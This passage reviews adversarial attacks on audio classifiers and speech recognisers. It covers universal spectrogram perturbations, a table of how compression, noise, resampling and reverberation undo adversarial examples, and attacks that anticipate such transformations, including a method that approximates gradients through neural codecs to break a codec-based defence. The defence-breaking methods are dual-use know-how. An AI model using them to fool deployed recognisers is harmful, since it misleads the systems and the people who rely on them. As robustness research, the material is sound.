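#### What a fixed sound can do to a spectrogram

A universal perturbation can't reliably cancel part of a recording, because phases differ between recordings. On average their powers add, so magnitudes of 4 and 3 typically give 5. The perturbation therefore mostly adds energy in quiet cells of the spectrogram, so it should be better at adding signs of a new sound than at hiding a loud one.

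Vadillo and Santana's results are more direct evidence about spectrogram-based input, and there the success rate varied widely between classes.

### Noise, compression, resampling and reverberation

Recordings often change on the way to a classifier, and a defender can also change them on purpose. Subramanian and colleagues applied ten such changes to their 2019 adversarial examples, which had average SNRs of 50 to 56 dB. They resampled the recordings to a lower rate and back, which removes high frequencies, and simulated the echo of a large hall. The results are averages over four attacks and five networks:

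| Change to the recording | Wrong label stays | Original label returns | Another wrong label | Unaltered clips that change label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 320 kbps | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| MP3, 48 kbps | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 81.0% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| White noise, 40 dB | 31.7% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| White noise, 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% | 13.3% |
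| Resampling to 20 kHz | 47.9% | 44.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Resampling to 16 kHz | 42.4% | 47.9% | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 27.9% | 41.7% | 30.3% | 44.6% |
| Hall reverberation | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Subramanian and colleagues recommend noise at 20 dB as the most consistent defence, but noise at 40 dB seems better because it restores almost as many labels and damages far fewer unaltered clips. Ordinary MP3 compression offers little protection, since more than four in five adversarial examples survive it at 128 kbps.

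The noise results also imply that the regions with wrong labels are narrow, at least where DeepFool finds them. Noise at 40 dB restored 76 per cent of the DeepFool examples, but random noise would restore at most half if the decision boundary were flat and DeepFool stopped just past it. Narrow regions fit the earlier explanation of why a large FGSM step so often fails.

Examples with a larger margin were more likely to keep their wrong label after noise was added. Under noise at 40 dB, 16 per cent of DeepFool examples did so, against 44 per cent of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples, which had about the same SNR but twice the average confidence. Confidence wasn't the only factor, however, since only 32 to 36 per cent of targeted examples kept their wrong label under the same noise, even though their average confidence was 0.97 or more.

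Resampling to 20 kHz restored the original label for 97.6 per cent of the adversarial examples made for the waveform DenseNet and 72 per cent of those made for the log-mel DenseNet. Resampling to this rate removes all frequencies above 10 kHz. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the restored labels to the loss of frequencies above 20 kHz, but their recordings were sampled at 32 kHz and contain nothing above 16 kHz. The perturbations for the waveform network apparently depended on frequencies between 10 and 16 kHz, which mel spectrograms represent with few rows.

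Waveform attacks can be even more fragile. Esmaeilpour and colleagues found that multiplying their adversarial waveforms by a small random number, which changes the volume, restored the correct labels, although they give no figures. This defense takes almost no effort, but an attacker can easily prepare for it.

### Attacks that expect the transformation

None of the attacks in the table took the transformations into account. An attacker who knows that the defender will add noise or compress the file can minimise the average loss over many random versions of the change:

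average over T of L( T(x + δ), t )

where T is a randomly drawn transformation, δ the perturbation and t the target label. The perturbation then has to work on the transformed recordings, and usually becomes larger. At 50 dB there is plenty of room for this, since making the perturbation ten times larger would still leave an SNR of 30 dB, though people might then hear it. Qin and colleagues' examples for playback in a room are of this kind.

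A defence that blocks gradients can seem robust when it isn't. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed attacked speech through neural codecs before recognition. These codecs replace each piece of the compressed signal with the nearest entry in a learned list, then repeatedly do the same with the remaining error. This rounding may discard the perturbation. It also blocks gradients, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change which entry is nearest.

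The defence worked well against PGD that ignored the codec and had a limit of 0.001. The error rate of the recogniser Whisper was 38.5 per cent without a defence, about 19 per cent after MP3 or Opus compression at very low bitrates, and 9 to 11 per cent after the neural codecs. For a second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the error rate from 10 to about 17 per cent.

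Prescott and colleagues then attacked the recogniser and codec together. Their first version computed gradients as if the codec returned its input unchanged. With a limit of 0.005, five times the earlier one, it produced an error rate of only about 7 per cent in Whisper. An attack that accounts for the defence and is allowed a larger perturbation should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the search had evidently failed. Their second version replaced the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries while computing gradients, and gradually sharpened the weights. It caused far more errors, especially at the stronger compression settings, and largely removed the advantage that medium compression had shown against ordinary PGD.
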